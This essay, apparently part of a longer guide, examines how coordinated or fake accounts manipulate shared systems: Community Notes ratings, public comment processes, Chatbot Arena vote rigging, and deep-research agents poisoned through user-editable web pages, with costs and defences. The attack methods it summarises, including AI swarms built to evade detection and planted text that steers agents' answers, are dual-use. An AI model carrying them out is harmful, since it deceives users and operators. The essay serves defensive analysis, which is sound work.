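Suppose 90 raters at −0.5 find a note helpful and ten at 0.5 do not. The line falls from 1 to 0 and is at 0.5 in the middle. With μ at 0.17 and raters of average generosity, the score is 0.33, so the note stays hidden even though 90% of raters liked it. Another 900 supporters at −0.5 would not change the score. If the ten at 0.5 also liked the note, it would be 0.83. (The real system also includes penalties that pull all the numbers towards zero, which this example leaves out.)

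This protects strongly against a group that openly takes one side, but a campaign that can place accounts on both sides needs very few of them. If two fake accounts at 0.5 rate the note helpful, the average rating on that side rises to 2/12, and the score rises to 0.41.

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether accounts could do this. Four of its seven authors work on Community Notes, and the team ran the tests on copies of X's public data. They had 100 simulated accounts each rate 100 existing notes as a person with a chosen viewpoint would. The model placed the accounts across most of the range of real users, from −0.4 to 0.4.

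They then calculated how many extra ratings it would take to push recent notes over the threshold. Of the notes with below-median scores, 7% needed fewer than ten extra ratings, or 10.7% if the accounts could reach the most extreme viewpoints. Among all notes below the threshold, the figures were 27.2% and 31.6%. No note in the range that X labels unhelpful could be lifted with fewer than ten. Selvam and colleagues estimated that lifting one note would cost about $30, nearly all of it for ten phone plans, since X requires a phone number for each rater.

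They also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. For example, if the existing raters are all at −0.5 and like the note, a new rater at −1 who dislikes it tilts the line upwards and raises its height at zero.

These numbers apply only to the core model. X has further safeguards, including a minimum of four helpful ratings from each side and checks for accounts that keep rating the same notes. After this research, it added a defence that resembles the lotteries in the last section. X asks some contributors to rate particular notes, recalculates the score from only those ratings, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. If X asked 1% of contributors about each note, a campaign would need about 100 times as many accounts to get ten of them into the sample, raising the cost from $30 to about $3,000.

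### Blocking a whole category of notes

A coalition may also try to hide good notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of X's published algorithm on simulated data with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. Some raters formed a coalition that gave low ratings to helpful notes from one side of the political spectrum and rated everything else honestly.

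When the coalition made up about 20% of raters, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes the coalition targeted, but still published notes from the other side as before. If honest raters were polarized or mostly rated notes from one side, a coalition of as little as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes. X's filter for unreliable raters failed against large coalitions because it evaluates raters against the final results, which the coalition had changed.

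This coalition must be much larger than the ten accounts that can lift a single note, because it is trying to control thousands of notes at once. As with votes on separate principles, an operator should ask both how many accounts it takes to change one chosen item and how many it takes to change the system.

Truong and colleagues also found that the algorithm often hid more than 40% of helpful notes when every rater was honest. Their simulated raters follow the model the algorithm assumes, so real raters might cause more errors because their views vary along more than one dimension. Requiring agreement across a divide makes it hard to publish anything, which helps anyone who wants to block publication.

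### How much information a correlated group carries

These rules for discounting groups seem reasonable, but none of them establishes how large the discount should be. A reply to Buterin's post suggested that a vote should count for less if it is easy to predict from other people's votes, because it adds little information. Statistics has an exact version of this principle for questions that have a right answer.

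Suppose n people each estimate the same quantity, and their errors have variance σ². If the errors are independent, the variance of the average error is σ²/n. Now suppose that every two people's errors have correlation r. The sum of the errors then has n terms of size σ² and n(n − 1) shared terms of size rσ², so the variance of the average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent people whose average would be equally accurate:

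n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.01, this is 1,000/10.99, or about 91. The table shows how quickly the number falls.

| Correlation between errors | 1,000 people count as | 100,000 people count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.0001 | 909 | 9,091 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 990 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 99.9 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

As the number of people, n, grows, the effective size approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between their answers. With a correlation of 0.01, even a very large crowd carries no more information than 100 independent people. A thousand accounts that copy one person's answer have a correlation of 1, so together they carry only as much information as that one person.

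The formula also supports the preference for separate groups. If people's errors have a correlation of 0.1 within a group and none between groups, one group of 100 provides as much information as about nine independent people, while two groups of 50 provide as much as about 17. Doubling a single group from 50 to 100 members adds less than one independent person's worth of information.

An operator can estimate r with test questions whose answers are known. If the average error of 1,000 people has 11 times the variance across questions that it would have if their errors were independent, r is about 0.01. Agreement alone doesn't show that errors are correlated, because people who are all right also agree. The 1,000 donors who back a good project may have highly correlated answers but almost uncorrelated errors, and a rule based on their answers would still discount them.

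A campaign that knows about the test questions can also give varied answers to them and then vote together on the question it cares about. The estimate of r then reflects only how the accounts answered questions the campaign had no stake in. The simulated accounts on Community Notes did something similar when they built up different histories before rating the same note.

In the running example, there may be no right answer. A user who wants an assistant that gives its opinions freely is stating a preference, so there is no error for other users to share. An operator can use the formula to work out how much 1,000 similar answers reveal about a fact or about what other users want. Whether those 1,000 people should have less say over the assistant is a question of fairness, which the next section discusses.

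## Deciding whether coordinated input deserves less weight

Suppose 100 tenants tell their landlord that the building is at 15 degrees. If they all read the same thermometer in the lobby, the landlord has only one reading, and it may be wrong. But if they say they are cold, then 100 people are cold, and sharing a boiler doesn't reduce that number.

Input to a shared model can be evidence about a fact, in which case correlated reports repeat information and should count for less, as the formula for effective sample size shows. Input can also express people's interests, and then each person's interest counts even if many others share it.

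To tell which kind it has, an operator can ask what the thousandth identical answer adds to the other 999. It adds nothing if the question is whether a medicine is safe with alcohol and everyone has read the same leaflet. But if people are asked how readily the assistant should offer opinions, each identical answer shows that one more person wants the same thing and will be affected by the result.

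People sometimes express an interest that isn't their own. Miller and colleagues, whose CO-QF rule gives linked donors less weight, still judge the outcome by adding up each person's own benefit in full. They exclude only the satisfaction people take in their friends' benefit, because including it would count the same benefit twice. By this standard, an association member who wants 0.4 but enters 1 out of loyalty is partly repeating other people's wishes, while a member who personally wants 1 deserves full weight.

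### Questions that mix facts and interests

Many companies ask people to rate whether an answer is harmful, and such a rating can be a judgment about a fact. Suppose an AI assistant tells a user that it is safe to stop taking a certain medicine abruptly, and 1,000 members of a patients' group rate the answer harmful. Whether stopping is dangerous is a medical question. If the members all learned of the danger from the group's newsletter, their ratings may carry no more information than those of a few people, and one pharmacist may be a better guide.

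Now suppose the assistant jokes about the illness, and the same members rate the joke harmful because it humiliates them. In this case the raters are the people harmed, so 1,000 honest ratings mean the joke harmed 1,000 people.

Raters might press a single "harmful" button because they think someone might get hurt by following the answer, or because the answer hurts them personally. An operator could ask about these separately, then discount correlated replies to the first question and count every reply to the second in full.

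Preferences can also rest on factual mistakes. Some users may want the assistant to avoid discussing elections only because they read a false report that the assistant favours one party. The decision still affects them, so it would be better to publish the facts and ask them again than to give their preferences less weight.

A less obvious mixture arises because most users never answer, and the operator treats the answers it gets as evidence about everyone else. Suppose only 5,000 of the 100,000 users in the running example respond. They include all 1,000 members of an association, who sincerely want 1, and 4,000 others, whose answers average −0.1. The plain average is 0.12, which treats the association as a fifth of all users. If each member counts once and the other 4,000 stand for the remaining 99,000 users, the average is −0.089.

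The correction removes only the extra weight that members had as stand-ins for people who never joined. It assumes that the operator knows who belongs to the association and that the other 4,000 are typical of users who stayed silent.

### The case for a discount

A small organized group can outweigh a much larger number of people who aren't organized. Suppose a change is worth $100 to each of 1,000 people and costs each of 99,000 others $2. It does $198,000 of harm and only $100,000 of good, but hardly anyone will organize over $2. If the operator listens only to the people who give input, the change will probably pass.

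The size of the loss matters, though. If each of the 99,000 lost 90 cents, the total harm would be $89,100 and the minority ought to win. People often organize because they care a great deal, and giving organized groups less weight would ignore that.

The people who ran Gitcoin's funding rounds gave a different reason for distrusting popularity. They told Miller and colleagues that donors don't have time to read every project's description, so they support the names they remember. The organizers would presumably accept popularity as the basis for deciding an election, but they were treating donations as evidence of quality, and a large following proves little about quality.

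One party may also control all the accounts in a coordinated group. A firm with 1,000 accounts has one interest and one opinion, so its accounts together deserve the weight of one participant, whether the question is about interests or opinions. They deserve less weight because one party controls them, and agreement between accounts suggests such control but doesn't prove it.

### The case against

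Unions, patients' groups and religious minorities do coordinate. Their members have similar experiences, read the same material and often decide together what to ask for. Many of them organized because nobody listened to them individually. A rule that flags similar answers would catch these groups early, along with strangers who reached the same view independently.

Someone also has to decide how to group people, and the result can depend heavily on that decision. Under the voting version of CO-QF, an association of 1,000 members counts as about 32 people if the operator treats it as one group, but as 100 if the operator treats its ten local branches as separate groups. To group users accurately, a company might need to know their religion, illnesses or union membership, which many people have good reasons to keep private.

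The company may have its own reasons to weaken a group. Solanki and colleagues raise the concern that a platform could use privacy as a pretext for resisting collective action, because their experiments suggested that private training increases the number of people a group needs to change a model. They compare this to employers citing privacy law to withhold workplace data from workers' representatives during bargaining. But they found no specific evidence of any platform using privacy against the kind of collective action they study.

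The concern about what a company could do is reasonable but so far hypothetical. A correlation discount would suit such a company better, since it targets groups directly and doesn't require the noise that made some of the private models much less accurate. An operator who adopts one should therefore publish the rule before the input arrives and apply it equally to groups that support the company.

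### How US agencies treat mass comments

Government agencies in the United States have faced this problem for years. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation explains that before most new rules take effect, an agency must publish a proposal, accept public comments, and respond to all the significant or material ones. The process is not a vote. If 10,000 people send the same form letter, it usually contains one argument, which the agency can answer once.

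This treats comments as evidence and largely ignores that they also express interests. The Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group, argues in an essay that agencies should take mass expressions of public views more seriously. The essay mentions the more than 4 million comments on the Clean Power Plan, which the Environmental Protection Agency proposed in 2014. Free Press, which campaigns on media policy, objects to treating comments from the general public like fraudulent ones.

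Real supporters who sign a form letter have interests, so an agency that cares about public preferences shouldn't count 10,000 of them as one. But their number is a poor guide to what the public wants. Even if each of those 4 million comments had come from a different person, the commenters would have been little more than 1% of Americans.

The best-known fraud occurred in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission was preparing to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. The investigation found that the fake comments came from more varied sources than the bots Adler and colleagues blamed.

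According to The Daily Beast, about 8.5 million comments came from a secret campaign by large broadband companies, and one 19-year-old student submitted about 7.7 million using automated software and invented identities. The broadband campaign hired marketing firms to collect comments, and these firms submitted millions of fraudulent ones. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million, or about 52 cents per comment if they supplied all 8.5 million.

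Discounting similarly worded comments can't separate this fraud from a genuine form letter. The test should be whether the people named on the comments exist and agreed to send them, and the surest way to find out is to ask them.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million Californians, voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most agenda items attract fewer than ten comments. A consultant had hired the advocacy firm CiviClick to run the email campaign, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a *Los Angeles Times* investigation that appeared in Government Technology.

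The district's staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that only five replied, of whom two confirmed that they had sent a message and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of false emails could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Staff also found several messages from a single CiviClick address that appeared to come from different people. Another email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written.

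Agency insiders told the *Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. The consultant claimed the same in a sponsored article, but he had an obvious interest in saying so. By his count, almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge. Nobody can show that the emails decided the vote, though it would have been a tie if one board member had switched sides.

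CiviClick's chief executive said the firm had contacted more than half a million people. Even if all 20,000 emails were genuine, they came from about 4% of those people and about 0.1% of the district's residents, so the board would have been wrong to treat them as representative of public opinion.

It is also unclear whether AI wrote them. CiviClick advertises AI tools that personalize messages, but its chief executive told Takemura that it did not use those tools in this campaign. The Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that state lawmakers have asked for an investigation. The Sierra Club had supported the rules.

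In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people also denied sending comments that a campaign had submitted in their names through Speak4, another firm that advertises its use of AI. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails about a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had never written to them.

By June 2026, some agencies were considering systems to screen out comments that AI might have written, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Agencies also use AI to analyze the thousands of comments that some proposals receive, according to Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation quoted in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026).

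Screening out AI text would be a mistake, because honest people use AI to write. In *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) had participants draft public comments with and without a language model. The model made writing much easier for people at every level of education. It did not help them understand the policy, yet the comments they wrote with it scored consistently higher on quality. An agency that weighs reasons therefore can't assume that the sender of a well-written comment knows the subject.

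### Fake accounts that do not look alike

Discounting similar input reduces the influence of fake accounts only if they behave alike. The blog Schneier on Security (2021) said the 2017 fraud was discovered because it was crude, and warned that AI was making it possible to produce convincing comments in large numbers.

The threat has since grown beyond comments. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of AI-run accounts that keep the same identities over time and pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content. These *swarms* adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision, so one person could operate thousands of accounts.

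Most detectors look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. A swarm can evade them by giving each account its own slang, profile picture and posting times. Genuine campaigns, meanwhile, often produce bursts of similar messages, because people respond to the same news or appeal. Schroeder and colleagues also expect attackers to train swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements.

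Their article in *Science* projects from what AI systems can already do and does not measure a swarm in action. It also cites research that found Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. That finding is less reassuring for someone who runs a shared model, because a swarm that submits ratings doesn't have to persuade people as long as the operator counts its ratings.

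Suppose 1,000 union members send the same template answer, and a swarm of 1,000 accounts takes the opposite side in 1,000 different wordings. A detector flags 90% of the union members and 10% of the swarm, and the operator cuts the weight of each flagged account to a tenth. The union then counts as 190 people and the swarm as 910, whereas without the discount the two sides would have cancelled out.

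These detection rates are invented, but the discount helps the swarm whenever the detector flags a larger share of the union than of the swarm. The union could respond by asking a chatbot to reword each member's answer. An honest group would then have learned to hide its coordination, and the operator would know less about who is organizing.

### Disclosure, identity checks and separate channels

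An operator can ask people to disclose who organized, paid for or helped to write their input. Schroeder and colleagues see a legitimate use for personal AI tools if users disclose them and don't impersonate anyone, since these tools could help people who lack time or fluency in a language. California already requires people to disclose automated accounts they use to influence others on political or commercial matters, though its 2019 law doesn't mention AI.

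Dishonest campaigns will ignore a requirement to disclose coordination, and honest groups will too if disclosure reduces their weight. On questions of preference, an operator should therefore promise full weight to real people who coordinate openly, and penalize only those who conceal who controls an account.

The earlier correction for silent users conflicts with this promise. The 1,000 members would reduce their share of the result from 20% to 1% by disclosing their membership. A random sample avoids the conflict because the operator can find out what silent users want without asking anyone which groups they belong to.

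Identity checks address hidden control more directly. An effective check would have stopped the student's 7.7 million comments without affecting any genuine form letters. The air district is considering a secure portal for comments, which could serve as a partial check. Schroeder and colleagues warn that dissidents and whistleblowers depend on anonymity, and suggest letting people post anonymously after passing a check, as personhood credentials would allow.

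Organizations could also have their own channel. A patients' group, for example, would submit one signed statement with its arguments, evidence, funding and number of members, and the company would reply in writing, as agencies do with material comments. The group's members would still rate answers and vote as individuals. The group's argument would then count once, however many people repeat it, and each member's preference would keep its full weight.

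This favours organizations that can afford staff to write submissions, though AI help may narrow that gap. A group's leaders may also want different things than its members do, especially if the group depends on a sponsor. If members agree to let the operator link their votes to the group, the operator can check whether they support the group's statement.

Some operators will still reduce the weight of accounts that look coordinated. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account as coordinated and to have a process for correcting false positives. The operator of a shared model could do this by notifying the account's holder and restoring full weight to anyone who passes an identity check. Each of the 1,000 union members could pass the check, but the swarm's owner would have to find 1,000 people willing to take it.

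## Testing a cap with a simulated campaign and stating what it guarantees

An operator who uses a cap, an identity check and perhaps a discount can test them by running a simulated campaign against a copy of the system. The test can show what separate calculations for each measure don't, including how well the measures work together and whether a small change in the capped number causes a large change in behaviour, as it did with the recommender's cut-off.

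1. List every channel through which outsiders can change the model. In the running example, these might include the survey, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, text collected for training, and web pages that the assistant reads while answering.
2. Decide what the cap counts in each channel: a rating, an account or a person.
3. Choose coalition sizes that a real campaign could reach. One of Idena's operators had over 1,400 people, CiviClick's campaign produced 20,000 emails, and one student submitted 7.7 million comments. For fake accounts, divide a plausible budget by the price of an account.
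4. Simulate coordinated input at each size, with several strategies.
5. Measure how the model's behaviour changes, and compare this with the effect of the same amount of ordinary input.
6. Repeat the test with identity checks and discounts switched on, and let the simulated campaign adapt to them.

Step 5 can take a lot of data. Suppose the assistant volunteers an opinion in 20% of test conversations and the operator wants to detect a rise to 21%. For that rise to be twice the standard error, the operator needs about 13,000 conversations before the simulated campaign and another 13,000 after it.

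In step 6, keeping the number of accounts fixed can easily make a defence look better than it is. If an identity check catches 90% of fake accounts, a campaign that buys 1,000 keeps only 100, but a richer campaign can buy 10,000 and keep 1,000. The result to report is the price of a working account, which the check has raised from 50 cents to $5.

### Vote manipulation on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that ranks AI models. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site then reveals the names. It converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, under which a model with score a beats one with score b with probability

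e^a/(e^a + e^b).

Companies also use this formula to train reward models on human comparisons. Researchers can download many of Arena's past votes, so Arena is a convenient place to test a campaign.

To vote for a particular model, a campaign has to recognize that model's answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that a simple classifier based on word counts could do this with over 95% accuracy for most models, given well-chosen prompts. They also simulated a campaign on a log of about 1.7 million votes. The campaign voted only when an answer appeared to come from its target model, and they recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 queries.

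The table shows their results for three models. The last two columns give the number of accounts a campaign would need if the site allowed each account 100 votes or 100 queries.

| Change in rank | Votes | Queries | Accounts at 100 votes each | Accounts at 100 queries each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 | 7 | 450 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 | 32 | 2,060 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 | 4 | 240 |

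The site chooses the models at random, so most queries don't involve the target. A limit on queries therefore forces this campaign to use about 65 times as many accounts as the same limit on votes.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues calculate the cost of an attack as

accounts × price per account + actions × cost per action + cost of the classifier.

The classifier's estimated cost is $440. At 50 cents an account, moving the fifth-placed model to the top under the query limit would cost about $1,470, plus the cost of the queries. A suggested defense is to reject repeated prompts, so that the campaign has to train a new classifier for each prompt at about $2.20. For 206,000 queries, that would cost about $453,000.

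That estimate is probably much too high. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained a single classifier to tell 25 models apart, and it was right about 79% of the time on prompts that weren't in its training data. A campaign with such a classifier doesn't need to train another for every prompt.

Min and colleagues also found a more efficient strategy. A model's rank depends on its rivals' scores, so a campaign can help its target by voting against those rivals in comparisons where the target doesn't appear. In an idealized test where the campaign always knew which models it was judging, 20,000 new votes raised the target by an average of about ten places, compared with four for a campaign that voted only when its target appeared. The target still rose five or six places when it never appeared.

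They also included the comparison in step 5. About 27,000 ordinary new votes raised one model by one place, while their strategy raised it by 15 places.

None of these researchers manipulated the live ranking. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts to do so, and it already had bot protection and limits on use. Their results show what a campaign could do if it got past such defences.

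### When two votes decide first place

Before simulating a campaign, an operator can quickly check whether removing a few votes would change the result. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. Their method estimates each vote's influence, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the ranking exactly. Any change it finds is therefore real, but it may miss smaller sets that would also change the top model.

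| Ranking | Votes removed | Total votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, the second-placed model had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The formula gives such surprising results a lot of influence. Without those two votes, the second-placed model moved into first. MT-bench was much more stable, perhaps because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges.

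A campaign can't delete other people's votes, so this doesn't show that two votes are enough to change the winner. But a campaign could add equally surprising losses for the leader if the right pairs of models came up. When removing two votes changes the winner, the top two models are practically tied, and a cap can't protect such a small lead. An operator could declare a shared first place instead.

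### Manipulation with honest votes

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested several strategies on about 100,000 votes covering 55 models. One simple rule was to vote for the model being promoted whenever it appeared, and otherwise for the weaker of the two models. With up to 10,000 votes, this rule raised models by as many as 15 places, and a slower method that recalculated the scores before every vote raised them by as many as 20. Gaining two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes.

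The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the ranking. A campaign might therefore need about 50 times as many votes on Arena's main text ranking, which has over five million.

In a second strategy, the campaign asked questions in a language that the model it was promoting handled well, then voted truthfully on the answers. Prompts in Hungarian raised one model from 33rd to 18th place. Neither an identity check nor a search for dishonest votes would flag these voters. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, which amounts to a cap per topic.

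Companies can also gain by submitting near-copies of their own models. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that each copy gives the company another try at a high score. Two identical models get different scores by chance, and the company benefits from the higher one. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. A company that enters five copies instead of one raises its chance to 5/14, or about 36%.

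A simulation used Arena's published scores from January 2026 as the models' true quality. With one extra copy, some models gained seven or more places. The gains were largest in rankings with fewer than about 30 votes per pair of models, where chance matters most, and in parts of a ranking where many models had similar scores.

The voters in this simulation were honest and independent, so a cap on votes would not have helped. Hays and colleagues instead propose that each company rank its own models in advance. The site then limits each model's score to the lowest score among the models its company ranked above it, so a company can no longer enter two copies of a model and benefit from whichever gets lucky. In the same simulation, this removed almost all of the gain.

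The rule has a gap if companies can submit models one at a time. A company could see how its first copy did, rank a new one above it, and repeat this until one did well by luck. Hays and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave it for future work.

A campaign can also enter copies of someone else's model. Fleisig and colleagues added up to ten copies of a model that usually lost to the target but beat the target's rivals, which raised one target from 19th to fourth place. Combining such copies with well-chosen prompts raised one model by 45 places, while an operator who tested each strategy separately would have seen a gain of at most 20.

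Giving more weight to wins by strong models cut the largest gain from adding copies from 15 places to eight, but slightly raised the average gain, from 2.74 to 2.81. An operator should therefore measure both the worst case and the average.

### Defences that fail or backfire

Min and colleagues tested three defences against false votes:

- Suspending users who gave the same response many times in a row removed about 80% of the gain for a campaign that abstained whenever its target was absent. A campaign can avoid this by varying its responses.
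- A statistical test compared each user's votes with those of typical users. It caught some campaigns, but when one of them cast about 20% of its votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20% and the campaign lost less than 15% of its gain in rank.
- A filter discarded votes for a model that past results gave less than a 30% chance of winning. The more efficient campaigns still gained six or seven places.

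The last filter also discards honest votes. If one model beats another 75% of the time, the filter removes the other 25% of results, and the stronger model appears to win every time.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues considered campaigns that imitate typical users by copying the public ranking. They proposed showing users slightly altered scores, so that anyone who copied the scores would stand out. Larger alterations made detection easier but gave honest visitors a less accurate ranking.

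A defence can even make a campaign stronger. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which many evaluators run the same benchmark on a model and report its score. The system discards reports far from the median and averages the rest. It sets the cutoff using the *median absolute deviation*, the median distance between the reports and their median.

The researchers took 100 real reports and replaced some of them with the same inflated score. With 10 false reports, the result rose from 71.90 to 72.70, enough to overtake a rival model at 72.46. With 50 false reports, the filter kept all 50 but only 10 of the honest ones, which raised their share from 50% to 83%.

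This happened because the false reports agreed perfectly, while the honest ones varied naturally. The false reports pulled the median towards themselves and made the typical distance from it very small, so most honest reports looked like outliers. The remaining reports were also closer together, which made the wrong result look more precise.

On a contested question, a campaign with far fewer than half the accounts can choose which honest users such a filter discards. In the earlier example with two camps, 1,000 campaign accounts, 1% of the total, move the median from −0.8 to 0.8. More than half the answers then match the median exactly, so the median absolute deviation is zero and the filter discards all 49,900 people at −0.8. Without the campaign, the filter would still have discarded about half the honest users, but they would have been the 49,100 people at 0.8.

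### Channels outside the cap

A chatbot that searches the web can pick up a campaign's message without anyone rating an answer or filling in a survey. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied AI agents that search the web and write reports. Across 176 questions, 17–23% of the pages that three open systems retrieved were ones the public can edit or comment on, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles. The same few pages often came up for many questions on a topic.

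The researchers altered the search results before the agent saw them, so nothing false appeared on the real web. In one test, they added a sentence praising an invented restaurant to a Reddit result, and the agent recommended the restaurant. When the search returned the altered text, as few as 13 words on one page were enough for agents to mention the planted name in 38–51% of reports. The search returned that text in 57–76% of runs, so the overall rate was probably between 20% and 40%.

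An influence cap on user feedback has no effect on an attack made through pages that the public can edit. Ignoring all such pages blocked the attack, but it made the reports worse.

Companies are already trying to exploit this channel. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes firms that advertise Reddit product placement as a way to change AI search results. A forum for "biohackers" banned discussion of peptides because its moderators couldn't keep up with the fake posts promoting them.

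How well this works in practice is less clear. Reddit told 404 Media that it has long experience removing manipulated content, and that such tactics can backfire when users notice them. Reddit has an interest in saying so, as do marketing firms in claiming success. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the attack on commercial systems without putting false text on the real web. However, 12.1% of the citations from one such system, Gemini Deep Research, led to pages with user-generated content.

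*Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) discusses the Ballot Brief, a site about the US elections that one man runs and builds with AI for chatbots to read. In tests by the Washington Post, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers to election questions, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. One person therefore reached a large share of the answers without using fake accounts.

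A citation shows that the chatbot used the site, but not that the answer was wrong or would have been different without it. An operator can measure the site's effect by asking the same questions with the site removed from the search results and comparing the answers. Citation counts also don't show whether the answers change anyone's vote.

An operator could limit how much of an answer may rest on one website, much as a cap limits one account's influence. But one owner can run many websites, so this cap would also be vulnerable to Sybil attacks.

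### A model statement

For the survey in the running example, the operator can state a limit without a simulation, because k accounts can move the average by at most 2k/n. The privacy guarantee adds nothing useful here, since with ε = 0.1 it barely limits the influence of a group of just 50.

The operator also has to decide at how many accounts the guarantee stops being useful. The formula holds for any number, but with 5,000 accounts it allows a shift of 0.1, which could bring an honest average of −0.1 to zero. A campaign would need either 5,000 users who would otherwise have entered −1 or about 9,100 fake accounts among the 100,000 to cause that shift.

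Using the hypothetical price of 50 cents an account, the statement could read:

> This guarantee covers our survey on how readily the assistant offers opinions, but not ratings of the assistant's answers, the text we train it on, or the web pages it reads. We average 100,000 answers between −1 and 1, with equal weight for every account, so a group that controls 1,000 accounts can move the average by at most 0.02. We expect an average near −0.1, so the shift is about 0.011 if the group's members would otherwise have answered like everyone else. A group of 5,000 accounts could move the average to zero, so we do not promise that the result will stay on the same side of zero against groups of that size or larger. These limits hold whether the accounts are real, fake or bribed, and whether or not honest users influence each other. They assume that our server enforces the range and that all 100,000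 accounts answer. If only 20,000 answer, a group with 1,000 accounts can move the average by up to 0.1. We estimate that 1,000 fake accounts cost $500, but real supporters may cost an organizer nothing. The limits apply to the survey average. We separately test how a shift of 0.02 changes the assistant's behaviour, and we publish the results with this statement.
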